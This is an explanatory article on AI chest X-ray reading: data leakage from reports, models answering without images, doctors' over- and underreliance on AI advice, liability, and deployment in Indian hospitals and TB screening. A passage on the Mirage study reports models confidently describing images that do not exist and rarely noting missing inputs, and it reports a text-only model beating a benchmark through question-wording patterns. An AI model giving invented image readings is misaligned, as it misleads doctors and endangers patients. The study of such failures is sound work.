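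The benefit varied a lot between studies. In a 1992 study by Song and colleagues, eight readers interpreted 109 X-rays of various kinds, and their average AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.84 with the history. In a 1997 study by Tudor, described in *Radiology reporting*, five experienced radiologists improved only from 77 to 80 percent accuracy with clinical information. They always read without it first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Cooperstein and colleagues found that the history made no significant difference for five readers of 247 chest X-rays.

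The history can also lead radiologists to report disease that is not there. In 1981, Doubilet and Herman tested readers on seven chest X-rays with subtle abnormalities. The readers found 38 percent of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84 percent when it suggested them, but the history had also suggested all nine false alarms. In a 1993 study of children's chest X-rays, radiologists reported more signs of bronchiolitis on ambiguous but normal images when the history suggested the disease.

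A patient's history probably helps radiologists mainly by guiding their search of the image. In 1994, Berbaum and colleagues had nine readers assess 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. The AUC was 0.675 without the history, 0.693 when readers got it after looking at the image, and 0.745 when they got it first. Only giving it first improved the AUC significantly. If the history just changed the odds of a diagnosis, it should have helped as much afterwards as before.

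Newer data from Sharma and colleagues support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Readers who mentioned the clinical context while talking through an X-ray were right 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 24.9 percent for those who did not. Readers chose whether to mention it, so some of the gap may exist because more careful readers mentioned it more often. The gap was largest for pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and lung opacity, for which the referral often names or strongly implies the diagnosis.

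These results give a rough scale for judging a model's loss of accuracy. A model that lost three points without the history would lose as much as Tudor's radiologists did, while the 16-point loss in the invented example would be much larger. A proper comparison would require radiologists to read the same X-rays as the model, with the same data withheld.

### When the added data contain the diagnosis

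Leakage occurs when a model's input contains the answer it is supposed to predict. Radiology reports are the obvious source, especially in datasets whose labels came from those reports.

To measure how much this matters, Shahid and Iqbal trained separate models for different combinations of inputs, using 15,000 examinations with two images each. The labels for five findings came from the body and summary of each report. The table shows the average AUCs on 1,349 test examinations.

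| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| One image | 0.643 |
| Two images | 0.694 |
| Clinical indication | 0.749 |
| Two images and indication | 0.780 |
| Full report | 0.979 |
| Full report without the findings' names and synonyms | 0.973 |
| Two images and full report | 0.953 |

A model given only the report scored nearly perfectly. Deleting the names of the findings barely lowered the score, because a phrase such as "blunting of the left corner" still indicates an effusion. Adding the images to the report made the result worse. Removing reports like these will therefore lower a model's score even if the model reads X-rays just as well as before.

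Removing explicit wording did not lower performance in another setting either. *LUNG-KGMM* (2026) studied models that predict lung cancer up to six years ahead. Using reports alone gave an AUC of 0.854, which rose to 0.873 after the researchers deleted direct mentions of cancer and its treatment. The remaining text may describe legitimate risk factors, such as a suspicious nodule, which are useful evidence for predicting future cancer.

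The clinical indication differs from the report because the referring doctor writes it before the X-ray. Here it predicted the labels better than two images did. Only seven test indications named edema or an effusion, so those mentions can't explain the result. But Shahid and Iqbal's image network had been trained only on everyday photographs, which probably made the images seem less informative than they are. The radiologists who wrote the reports had probably read the indication. If it influenced what they reported, as in the bronchiolitis study, it also influenced the labels.

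*Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) reports a very similar AUC for the indication alone, 0.745. Adding clinical information to a model that already used several images raised the AUC by 4.4 percent, so the images already contained much of the useful information.

*MoMA* (2025) tested a system for grading chest injuries. Adding laboratory results to clinical notes and X-rays raised the system's F1 only from 0.834 to 0.836, possibly because the notes already mentioned the important results. When two inputs overlap like this, removing either one may barely lower the score, even though the information they share matters.

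### Deleting the report from a finished model

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues blanked inputs to MedGemma-27B without retraining it. They asked the model 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 X-rays from 293 patients in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50 percent.

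| Input besides the question | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Report and image | 71.7% |
| Report alone | 77.0% |
| Image alone | 66.5% |

Deleting the report lowered the score by about 5 points, and deleting the image raised it by about the same amount. The labels came from the reports, so an answer based on the X-ray counts as wrong whenever it differs from the report, even if the report omits a finding. The higher score without the image therefore doesn't mean the images misled the model.

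To measure dependence more directly, the researchers kept the report and the question but substituted a different X-ray, usually of the same patient. The model changed its answer 4.3 percent of the time with the report and 20.9 percent without it, so it relied far more on the image when it had no text. In a smaller version of the test, with one question per X-ray, they rewrote the relevant sentences of the report to state the opposite. The model's agreement with the original label fell to 4.3 percent, and adding a warning that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

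That smaller test also checked whether the effect of deleting the report came from the unfamiliar blank it left. Swapping the X-ray changed 1.4 percent of answers when the full report was present, 10.3 percent when it was deleted and 8.2 percent when neutral text of the same length replaced it. Neutral text therefore produced about three quarters of the effect of deleting the report, which suggests that the report's content mattered more than the gap.

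This is good evidence that the model relied on the report, but doing so is not always a mistake. A radiologist's report is an expert reading, and a model that follows an accurate one will usually be right. The danger is that a report may be out of date or belong to another patient. Deleting the report also did not make MedGemma use the images carefully, since it then answered yes almost every time to five of the 14 questions.

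Extra text can also lower accuracy. In a test described in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers added irrelevant earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, to questions about a chest X-ray. With five such reports, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66 for the model LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.70 to as low as 0.53 for another model, Janus-Pro. Removing the patient's record could improve the results of models like these.

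### Questions about a missing image

Withholding the image shows how well a model can answer from the remaining information. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers gave six models multiple-choice questions that paired a short case description with medical images. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.9 percent with the images and 67.6 percent without them. Scores on cases from the journal *JAMA* stayed fairly stable. Some of the accuracy without images is legitimate, because a description of symptoms can be enough for a diagnosis.

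*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six sets of questions about images and videos, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. Part of that is luck, since a model that scores 75 percent on four-option questions would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing at random. The models also rarely pointed out that anything was missing. On 200 questions about images that did not exist, they confidently described the image more than 60 percent of the time on average. If an X-ray failed to upload, a model might still give the doctor a detailed reading.

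Asadi and colleagues then trained a small language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with every image removed. On new questions from the same test, the model beat all the leading models and scored more than 10 percent higher than radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in how the test's writers worded the questions and answer options, and could not have diagnosed the patients, so a high score on this test is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

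Accuracy without the image can also depend on how a model responds when the image is missing. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer that three vision-language models gave to questions about findings was "no". Their accuracy then depended only on how often "no" was correct. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, often declined to answer because there was "no chest" in the photograph, which is the right response but would count as a failure in a simple accuracy figure.

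Lotfinia and colleagues therefore preferred to swap in another patient's X-ray, which at least resembles the images the models were trained on. A perfect reader would change every correct answer when the two patients differed on the finding in question and none when they didn't. The four systems that used the image changed 48 to 60 percent of their correct answers when the finding differed and 18 to 26 percent when it was the same. Another system, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question.

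A version of MedGemma that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3 percent overall, higher than two of the systems that had the X-rays. On questions from a set in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8 percent, mainly because it nearly always answered yes. On questions whose answers depended on the X-ray, the best vision-language model scored 10.4 points higher than the text-only version in balanced accuracy. Two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent on 200 cases split evenly between present and absent findings, while the eight systems scored between 50 and 73 percent.

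## When doctors rely on AI too much or too little

The Hyderabad findings describe models, and a model's accuracy alone doesn't show how many of its errors doctors would catch or how many of its correct answers they would reject. Several groups have tested this by giving doctors AI advice on X-rays, brain scans and invented patients, making some of it wrong, and recording what the doctors decided. The doctors followed a lot of wrong advice, but they also ignored a lot of correct advice, and in some settings ignoring it did more damage.

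### Four possible outcomes

AI advice can be right or wrong, and a doctor can accept or reject it.

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct diagnosis | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Correct diagnosis, if the doctor's own answer is right |

Reducing overreliance does not always make diagnoses more accurate. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who accepts all its advice gets 80 cases right and overrelies on the model in the other 20. A more sceptical doctor rejects half of the wrong advice and a fifth of the right advice, which corrects 10 of the model's errors but adds 16 new ones. That doctor overrelies half as often but gets only 74 cases right.

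More generally, suppose the model is right with probability p, and the doctor rejects a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, the doctor's accuracy is

p · (1 − r) + (1 − p) · w,

which is higher than the model's own accuracy only if w/r is greater than p/(1 − p). With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the doctor has to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 95 percent, the doctor has to be more than 19 times as likely. A sensible doctor with a very good model will therefore accept some wrong answers, because the doubts that would have caught them would have ruined more right ones.

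A count of the AI errors that doctors accept doesn't show how often the AI changed their answers. A doctor who accepts a false reading of pneumonia might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can tell the difference only if they record the doctor's answer before showing the AI's advice, or have doctors read the same images without AI.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong diagnosis

Suppose an X-ray shows a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, but a model instead reports pneumonia at the base of the right lung. A doctor who sees this report first starts from its answer, which psychologists call an anchor. A faint haze at the right base, which the doctor might otherwise have attributed to a shallow breath, now looks like evidence of pneumonia. A patient history that suggests a diagnosis can have the same effect, as it did in the 1981 experiment.

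If the model also draws a box around the base of the right lung, the doctor is likely to look there first and may stop once the haze seems to explain the patient's cough, without seeing the pneumothorax outside the box. Kittisut and colleagues recorded experts' gaze and found that they looked at half as much of the X-ray when they had AI help, though they had also seen the images before.

Time pressure makes the doctor less likely to catch the mistake. The only reliable check is to read the whole X-ray again as if the model had said nothing, which takes as long as reading it without the model. A department that bought the software to get through more X-rays will not want its doctors to do this every time. The effect of time pressure is plausible, but the main chest X-ray experiments did not vary how much time doctors had.

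### Boxes, heat maps and wrong advice

In a study published in the journal *Radiology*, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the design. Each physician read eight chest X-rays along with the patients' histories. They first looked at each X-ray on their own, then opened a simulated AI assistant's advice and decided whether to accept, change or reject it.

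The advice was right in 75 percent of the readings. In some cases it came with a box around the abnormal area, and in others with similar images from earlier patients. The table shows how often the physicians' final diagnosis was right.

| AI advice | With a box | With similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was wrong, the physicians were right only about a quarter of the time. Some of them would probably have misread those X-rays anyway, and RSNA gives no accuracy figure for the same X-rays without advice, so the whole drop can't be counted as overreliance. The drop is still very large, especially since the physicians had looked at the X-ray before seeing the advice.

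Weighting the rows by how often the advice was right gives physicians an overall accuracy of about 75.5 percent with boxes and 70.5 percent with similar images. A physician who accepted all the advice would have scored 75 percent, so the physicians' own judgement added almost nothing with boxes, and with similar images they did worse than the assistant alone.

The boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 2.5 points, which was too small a loss to distinguish from chance. The researchers worried about speed. They measured how quickly each physician agreed or disagreed with the advice, which they describe roughly as "reliance without verification". The boxes increased this measure even when the advice was wrong. Quick agreement may be a bad habit, but there was no clear sign in this experiment that it led to more wrong diagnoses than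 slower responses did.

An earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and others, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), also found that marks on the image help. The researchers gave physicians X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, with or without an annotation on the image, and told them the advice came from either an AI or a human radiologist. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was annotated and labelled as coming from an AI. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that internal medicine and emergency physicians who received annotations improved significantly.

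All of the advice in that experiment was correct, so a physician who accepted it without checking would have had a perfect score. The experiment is good evidence that annotations help people accept correct advice, but it can't show whether they also make people more likely to accept mistakes. The physicians did rate advice more highly when they thought it came from an AI, which suggests a risk.

The experiment closest to the Hyderabad question is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions the clinicians saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, and half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. If heat maps work as a safeguard, a clinician should notice that a biased model is relying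 on the wrong thing and ignore its answer.

Heat maps mostly didn't protect the clinicians from biased predictions. The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. An unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Because this study had an unaided baseline, the 11.3-point drop measures the harm from bad advice. The result also makes it doubtful that doctors would protect themselves from a model like those in the Hyderabad study by noticing that it highlights an odd region.

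### Why experience may not correct the error

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn to distrust a bad model after seeing enough of its mistakes. Its two experiments, with 223 physicians in total, involved treatment decisions rather than imaging. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

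In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The physicians gave the drug to 89.3 percent of the patients with that label and 55.7 percent of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer for both was 50.

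A physician could easily have thought that the results confirmed the labels. At those treatment rates, about 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48 percent of the others, only because fewer of the others got the drug. To notice the mistake, the physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave it to 78.3 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 36.8 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was 0. On average, a physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, compared with about 8 of the others. The physicians seem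 to have given these recoveries more weight than recoveries without the drug.

Vinas and colleagues point out that the task was much simpler than real practice and that the participants, recruited online, reported their own profession. The effect may also have little to do with AI, since the same team had earlier found it in members of the public without describing the labels as coming from an AI. The physicians had no other information about the patients, so it was reasonable to follow the labels at first, but their mistake was to keep following them after dozens of cases.

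Radiologists usually get much worse feedback than these physicians did. If a model wrongly reads an X-ray as normal and the radiologist accepts that reading, nobody orders the CT scan that would reveal the mistake, and the patient may go to another hospital months later. A model's missed cases could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, while a normal follow-up scan reveals its false alarms right away.

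Training in how AI works doesn't seem to be enough to protect doctors from overreliance either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had such training. Those given error-free recommendations from a language model scored 84.9 percent on diagnosis, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Both groups had AI help, so the gap includes the benefit of good advice that the second group missed as well as any harm from bad advice.

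Expertise in the task itself may help more. Song and colleagues in South Korea asked ten readers to assess 100 chest imaging cases, including X-rays and CT scans, with advice from language models. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, they concluded that expertise may protect readers from persuasive but wrong rationales. The study had only ten readers, so a few of them could have produced much of the difference between experts and novices.

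### When doctors ignore correct advice

The Hyderabad study warned about overreliance, but in a trial on brain scans, rejecting correct AI advice did more damage than following wrong advice. Yesil (October 2026) summarised the trial, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. The researchers had posted an earlier version as *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024).

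The 125 participants came from ten countries. Fifty were radiologists, and the rest were other physicians and medical trainees. Each participant checked 50 CT scans for bleeding inside the skull three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80 percent of cases. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, which is presumably when they needed it most.

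Correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. At that rate, a reader who would otherwise be right 80 percent of the time would be right about 88 percent of the time. The figure doesn't show how annotations affect readers when the AI is wrong. Reading was about two seconds faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Which error did more harm depends on how often the AI was right. It made 80 correct predictions and 20 wrong ones per 100 scans, so readers had four times as many chances to underrely as to overrely. If readers ignored 10 percent of the correct advice and followed 30 percent of the wrong advice, they would get 8 cases wrong through underreliance and 6 through overreliance, even though they would be three times as likely to err when the AI was wrong. If the AI were right on only 60 of the 100 scans, the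 same readers would get 6 cases wrong through underreliance and 12 through overreliance.

The brain-scan result and the Hyderabad warning may apply to different situations. Underreliance can be the bigger problem when a model works as well in the clinic as it did in testing. Overreliance can be the bigger problem when the model's accuracy has fallen, for example because the clinic lacks some of the data it was designed to use. Doctors would therefore need to know whether the model is still as accurate as it was in testing.

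The harm from an error also depends on what would have happened without the AI. When a reader misses a bleed and then rejects the AI's correct warning, they lose a chance to fix the mistake, but the diagnosis is no worse than it would have been without the AI. The AI does make the diagnosis worse when its wrong prediction leads a reader to drop a correct one. A hospital that wants to know whether AI could make its patients less safe should give more weight to this second kind of error. But a missed bleed can still harm the patient, even if the doctor would have missed it without the AI.

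Other results suggest that underreliance is common. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including spinal X-rays and knee MRI. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and their average accuracy then rose by only 2 percentage points. Rejecting good advice was both more common and more harmful than accepting bad advice. Answering first may have contributed to these rejections, because people are often reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. If so, a second-reader rule like the one American regulators set for mammography would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

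An August 2026 article in Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI on their own, but when the AI was better, adding a person led to worse results than the AI achieved alone. The earlier formula gives a simple reason for this. A person who is worse than the AI at a task will probably also struggle to spot the AI's few mistakes.

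Doctors' confidence is an unreliable guide to when they should overrule a model. Eyal Bercovich of the University of Haifa and Rambam hospital and Rakefet Ackerman of the Technion led a study in which doctors judged whether bone X-rays showed a tumour or were normal. The participants were 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, such as orthopaedists and paediatricians. They made 2,806 decisions on 48 X-rays, according to an August 2026 article in Hebrew on the Israeli news site ynet. On the hardest X-rays, they were correct about 37 percent of the time, but their confidence stayed at about 80 percent.

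Since there were only two answers, guessing would have given about 50 percent. The hardest X-rays were therefore misleading as well as unclear, with tumours that looked like normal bone or normal bone that looked like a tumour. Some of this may come from how researchers identify hard cases. If they choose the X-rays that most people got wrong, the score on them is bound to be low. The participants' unchanged confidence is more informative, because it suggests that they didn't realise which cases they were getting wrong.

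The study weakens the assumption that an unaided doctor is the safe alternative, although it involved no AI and no chest X-rays. A doctor who is 80 percent confident in a wrong answer will probably reject a model that disagrees. But a model trained on similar images might misread the same X-rays, so its second opinion would be most useful if it made mistakes on different cases from the doctor.

### AI readings in routine use

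Experiments usually show doctors many more wrong predictions than a good model would make in practice, and the doctors know that their answers won't affect anyone's treatment. Hospital data avoid both problems, but overreliance is harder to detect in them. At Northwell Health in New York, an AI tool checked CT scans for blood clots in the lungs for about 17 months. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that radiologists who had seen the AI's result disagreed with it in 2 percent of cases, and that the AI was right in 23 percent of those disagreements.

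Radiologists therefore wrongly rejected the AI's answer in about 5 of every 1,000 cases and rightly rejected it in about 15. In this hospital system, unlike in many of the experiments, their judgement clearly improved on the AI's. But any cases of overreliance would be among the 98 percent where they agreed with the AI, so counting disagreements can't reveal them.

Newer systems write the whole report instead of answering one question. Freeman (2025), in *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy*, describes one that Northwestern Medicine in Illinois built to draft X-ray reports. In routine use, it made documentation 15.5 percent more efficient on average without reducing accuracy. A draft may anchor a radiologist's judgment more strongly than a box on the image, because leaving the draft alone takes less effort than changing it.

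The largest recent evaluation of AI-drafted reports is favourable, but it comes from Aidoc, the company that makes the product. In November 2026, Aidoc released results for First Read, which drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study of more than 20,000 cases. Independent radiologists rated finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. The table shows how often they found a discrepancy likely to matter for the patient.

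| Type of image | Without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |

For chest X-rays, that is 15 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 reports, which would be a worthwhile improvement. It is also evidence against the idea that AI drafts generally make radiologists careless. If overreliance on First Read added errors, the tool must have prevented more errors than it caused.

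The comparison is fair only if both groups had similar patients and equally good radiologists. Reviewers can also share the original reader's mistakes because they too start from a written report, and a fluent draft that leaves out a small nodule may mislead both. Checking the reports against CT scans or the patients' later diagnoses would avoid this. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted First Read a breakthrough designation for drafting chest X-ray reports. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but it is not an approval.

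Some doctors could do worse with AI even if it reliably improved the average. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and Stanford found that AI affected clinicians' image reading differently, and Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* reports that AI sometimes interfered with a radiologist's performance. Nobody fully understands why. A hospital could learn which of its radiologists benefit by comparing each one's errors with and without AI, but serious errors are rare enough that this might take years.

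### How malpractice risk favours agreement

A radiologist deciding whether to overrule a model may also think about being sued. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock jurors simulated malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In another, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

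When the AI had flagged the condition that the radiologist missed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9 percent of the time in the first case and 78.7 percent in the second. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but Bettelheim's article doesn't give the lower figures, so the size of the effect isn't clear. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same either way, but the AI's correct flag made the mistake look easier to avoid.

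Fear of lawsuits should make doctors accept too many of a model's positive findings, but it gives them no reason to accept an all-clear that they doubt. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag leaves a record that a lawyer can show to a jury, while one who accepts a false flag and orders another scan is much less likely to end up in court. With the invented pneumothorax model from the accuracy table, a radiologist who never dared to overrule a flag would send 90 healthy people for further tests. Bernstein calls this defensive medicine, and it costs money and causes anxiety even when the tests are harmless.

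Real juries, unlike mock jurors, hear experts from both sides and deliberate at length, and there are few legal precedents so far. But doctors may act on their fear of liability before any court has ruled. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The year before, Johns Hopkins researchers argued that responsibility shifts unfairly to the person using the technology, and found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators.

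Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' legal risk, if doctors have time to do it. Knowing the AI's false-alarm rate could also help radiologists decide how much weight to give a flag, but only if someone has measured that rate on patients like theirs.

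## Use in Indian hospitals and the checks on it

AI already reads chest X-rays on a large scale in India, so the Hyderabad study's warning applies to software that doctors use now. Public hospitals run it on routine X-rays, private chains have bought it, and government health workers take it to villages and slums to look for tuberculosis (TB). A radiologist also reads the X-ray in some of these places, but in others only the software does.

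Goa's government hospitals use software from the Indian company Qure.ai to look for signs of lung cancer on routine chest X-rays. *Goa Crosses 1 Lakh Chest X-Rays Reviewed Using AI* (2026), a company announcement, reports that the software flagged more than 10,500 lung nodules in about 100,000 X-rays and that the programme identified 18 cancers. That is roughly one cancer for every 580 flagged nodules, although some patients may still have been waiting for tests. Another company release, *Qure.ai Unveils ‘AI in Action’ Report at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), says the software contributed to an estimated 35 percent rise in TB detection in Maharashtra. The company gives no comparison to separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the state.

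Manipal Hospitals, a private group operating in 24 Indian cities, uses a chest X-ray product from Harrison.ai, according to *Manipal Hospitals adopts Harrison.ai’s technology to improve patient outcomes*. The non-profit Wadhwani AI has a tool in five states that supports teleradiology, in which radiologists read images remotely. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Is Rewriting India’s Diagnostic and Healthcare Landscape* reports that a radiologist with AI tools can now produce up to 500 X-ray reports a day. At 500 reports in an eight-hour day, a radiologist has less than a minute for each X-ray, which leaves little time to check the AI's reading.

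### The report signed "AI-Radiologist"

On 14 November 2025, a chest X-ray report from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi, one of the country's leading public hospitals, spread across social media. It was labelled "Verified/AI-Radiologist" and described the patient's X-ray as normal. According to *Controversy erupts after AIIMS New Delhi X ray report* (Saha, 2025), a disclaimer at the bottom stated that the AI's findings were preliminary, were for clinicians only and should not be used alone for a diagnosis. It added that neither the hospital nor Qure.ai, whose software wrote the report, guaranteed its accuracy. A reader could easily take "verified" to mean that a person had checked the X-ray, but the disclaimer implied that this check had yet to happen.

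Sumer Sethi, the radiologist who shared the image, was mostly enthusiastic. In South First's *At AIIMS, an X-ray report now bears an AI’s signature* (2025), he called it "a big leap for medical tech" but cautioned that doctors must interpret such findings in context. Suvarankar Datta, a radiologist who trained at AIIMS and now researches AI, raised the main objection. He said in a video that the report belonged to a research study and that without a radiologist's signature it was "legally absolutely invalid". He accepted using AI for a first reading that a doctor then checks.

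AIIMS replied that its radiology department uses a clinically approved algorithm to sort chest X-rays by priority, because the department handles up to 1,000 a day. A radiologist reviews any X-ray for which someone notices a discrepancy in the AI's result, and some of those the AI flags as abnormal. The statement did not mention a research study. Neither Saha nor MedBound Times' *AIIMS Delhi's AI-Generated Radiology Reports* includes a response from Qure.ai.

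The disputed report was an all-clear, and the hospital's statement mentioned no routine review of all-clears. When the AI misses a disease, a radiologist will look at the X-ray only if someone already suspects a mistake. Some Indian radiology teams do check for missed disease. According to South First, they first read the X-rays the AI has flagged, then a sample of those it has cleared.

AIIMS also said it had tuned the algorithm for a high negative predictive value, which is the share of all-clears that are correct. If the disease is rare, this value, like accuracy, can be very high even for a program that clears everybody.

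Sensitivity is more informative, and SuperKalam's *More accurate, less workload*, which summarizes a newspaper article for exam candidates, reports a sensitivity of 99.7 percent for the AIIMS tool. At that rate, if 300 of a day's 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, the tool would miss about one. But a program can reach that sensitivity by flagging nearly every X-ray, and the summary doesn't give the tool's specificity. According to the summary, radiologists and clinicians review the AI's reports before deciding on treatment, a broader check than the one in the hospital's statement.

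### What Indian rules require

MedBound Times reports that India's device regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, treats this kind of AI as a medical device. It also reports that India has no enforced approval route equivalent to the American or European one. That may understate the rules, since India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 sort devices into four risk classes and require companies to hold a licence. It is unclear how much evidence from Indian patients the regulator required in 2026 before a company could sell software that reads chest X-rays.

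Datta objected about who may issue a diagnosis, which is a separate matter from product licensing. He said that several laws prevent software from diagnosing patients on its own, though neither news report names them, and that a trained specialist must sign every radiology report. He also said that hospitals can issue fully automatic reports only in research, with consent and ethics approval. A signature makes a doctor responsible for the report but doesn't show how carefully the doctor looked at the X-ray, so a radiologist can meet the requirement and still overrely on the AI.

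### Tuberculosis screening without a radiologist

About 10.6 million people worldwide fell ill with TB in 2025, around a quarter of them in India, according to Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026). To find cases earlier, India's government has been screening people who may never have gone to a clinic with a cough. The health ministry reported more than 110 million chest X-rays and 4.86 million detected cases from December 2024 to November 2026, according to Open Magazine's *India’s TB Mortality Fell 38%. How Far Is It From Ending TB?* (2026). About 31 percent of those cases were in people without symptoms.

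About 2,200 radiologists, each reading 100 X-rays a day for 250 days a year and doing nothing else, would have needed two years to read all of these. Singh (2026) writes that India already has too few radiologists to read its ordinary chest X-rays promptly and well. IANS's *AI can help doctors detect TB and lung cancer earlier* (2026) reports that experts at a chest physicians' conference in October made the same case for AI in primary health centres and mobile screening.

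In March 2025, the government was using DeepCXR, an Indian program that reads chest X-rays, in eight states and territories, according to The Week's *AI-driven tools used for TB screening under 100-day intensified campaign* (2025). The current campaign plan, Central TB Division's *TB Mukt Bharat Abhiyaan* (2026), adds more than 2,000 handheld X-ray machines that use DeepCXR. Indian Pharma Post's *Parliamentarians support intensified TB elimination in Jharkhand and Odisha* reports nearly 3,000 AI-enabled handheld units.

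Under the plan, health workers should offer an X-ray to everyone over 14 in 158,000 high-risk villages and urban wards. Each camp should take at least 100 X-rays. Its staff includes a medical officer, nurses, and radiographers to take the images. There is no radiologist on the staff, but specialists are available remotely. Anyone with an abnormal X-ray or one of ten symptoms, such as fever or weight loss, should get a molecular test, which looks for the TB bacterium's genetic material.

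The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) describes a study of screening in Delhi's slums with Qure.ai's software. The study, by Delhi health officials and the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease, covers nine months, up to March 2026.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Had a chest X-ray | 168,568 |
| Flagged by the software | 18,377 |
| Completed a molecular test | 16,866 |
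| Had confirmed TB | 877 |

Only 5.2 percent of the flagged people who completed a molecular test had TB. If the flagged people who weren't tested had it at the same rate, the software wrongly flagged about 17,400 people, and its specificity was about 90 percent. Its sensitivity is unknown because only people it had flagged were given molecular tests. If its sensitivity was 90 percent, roughly 100 of the approximately 150,000 people it cleared had TB. If it was 70 percent, roughly 400 did.

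Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that software may replace human readers in interpreting chest X-rays for TB screening and triage in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the evidence behind it as low certainty. It was based on evaluations of three products, and WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that their results could not be combined into a single estimate of accuracy. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline and approved six products that June, as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports.

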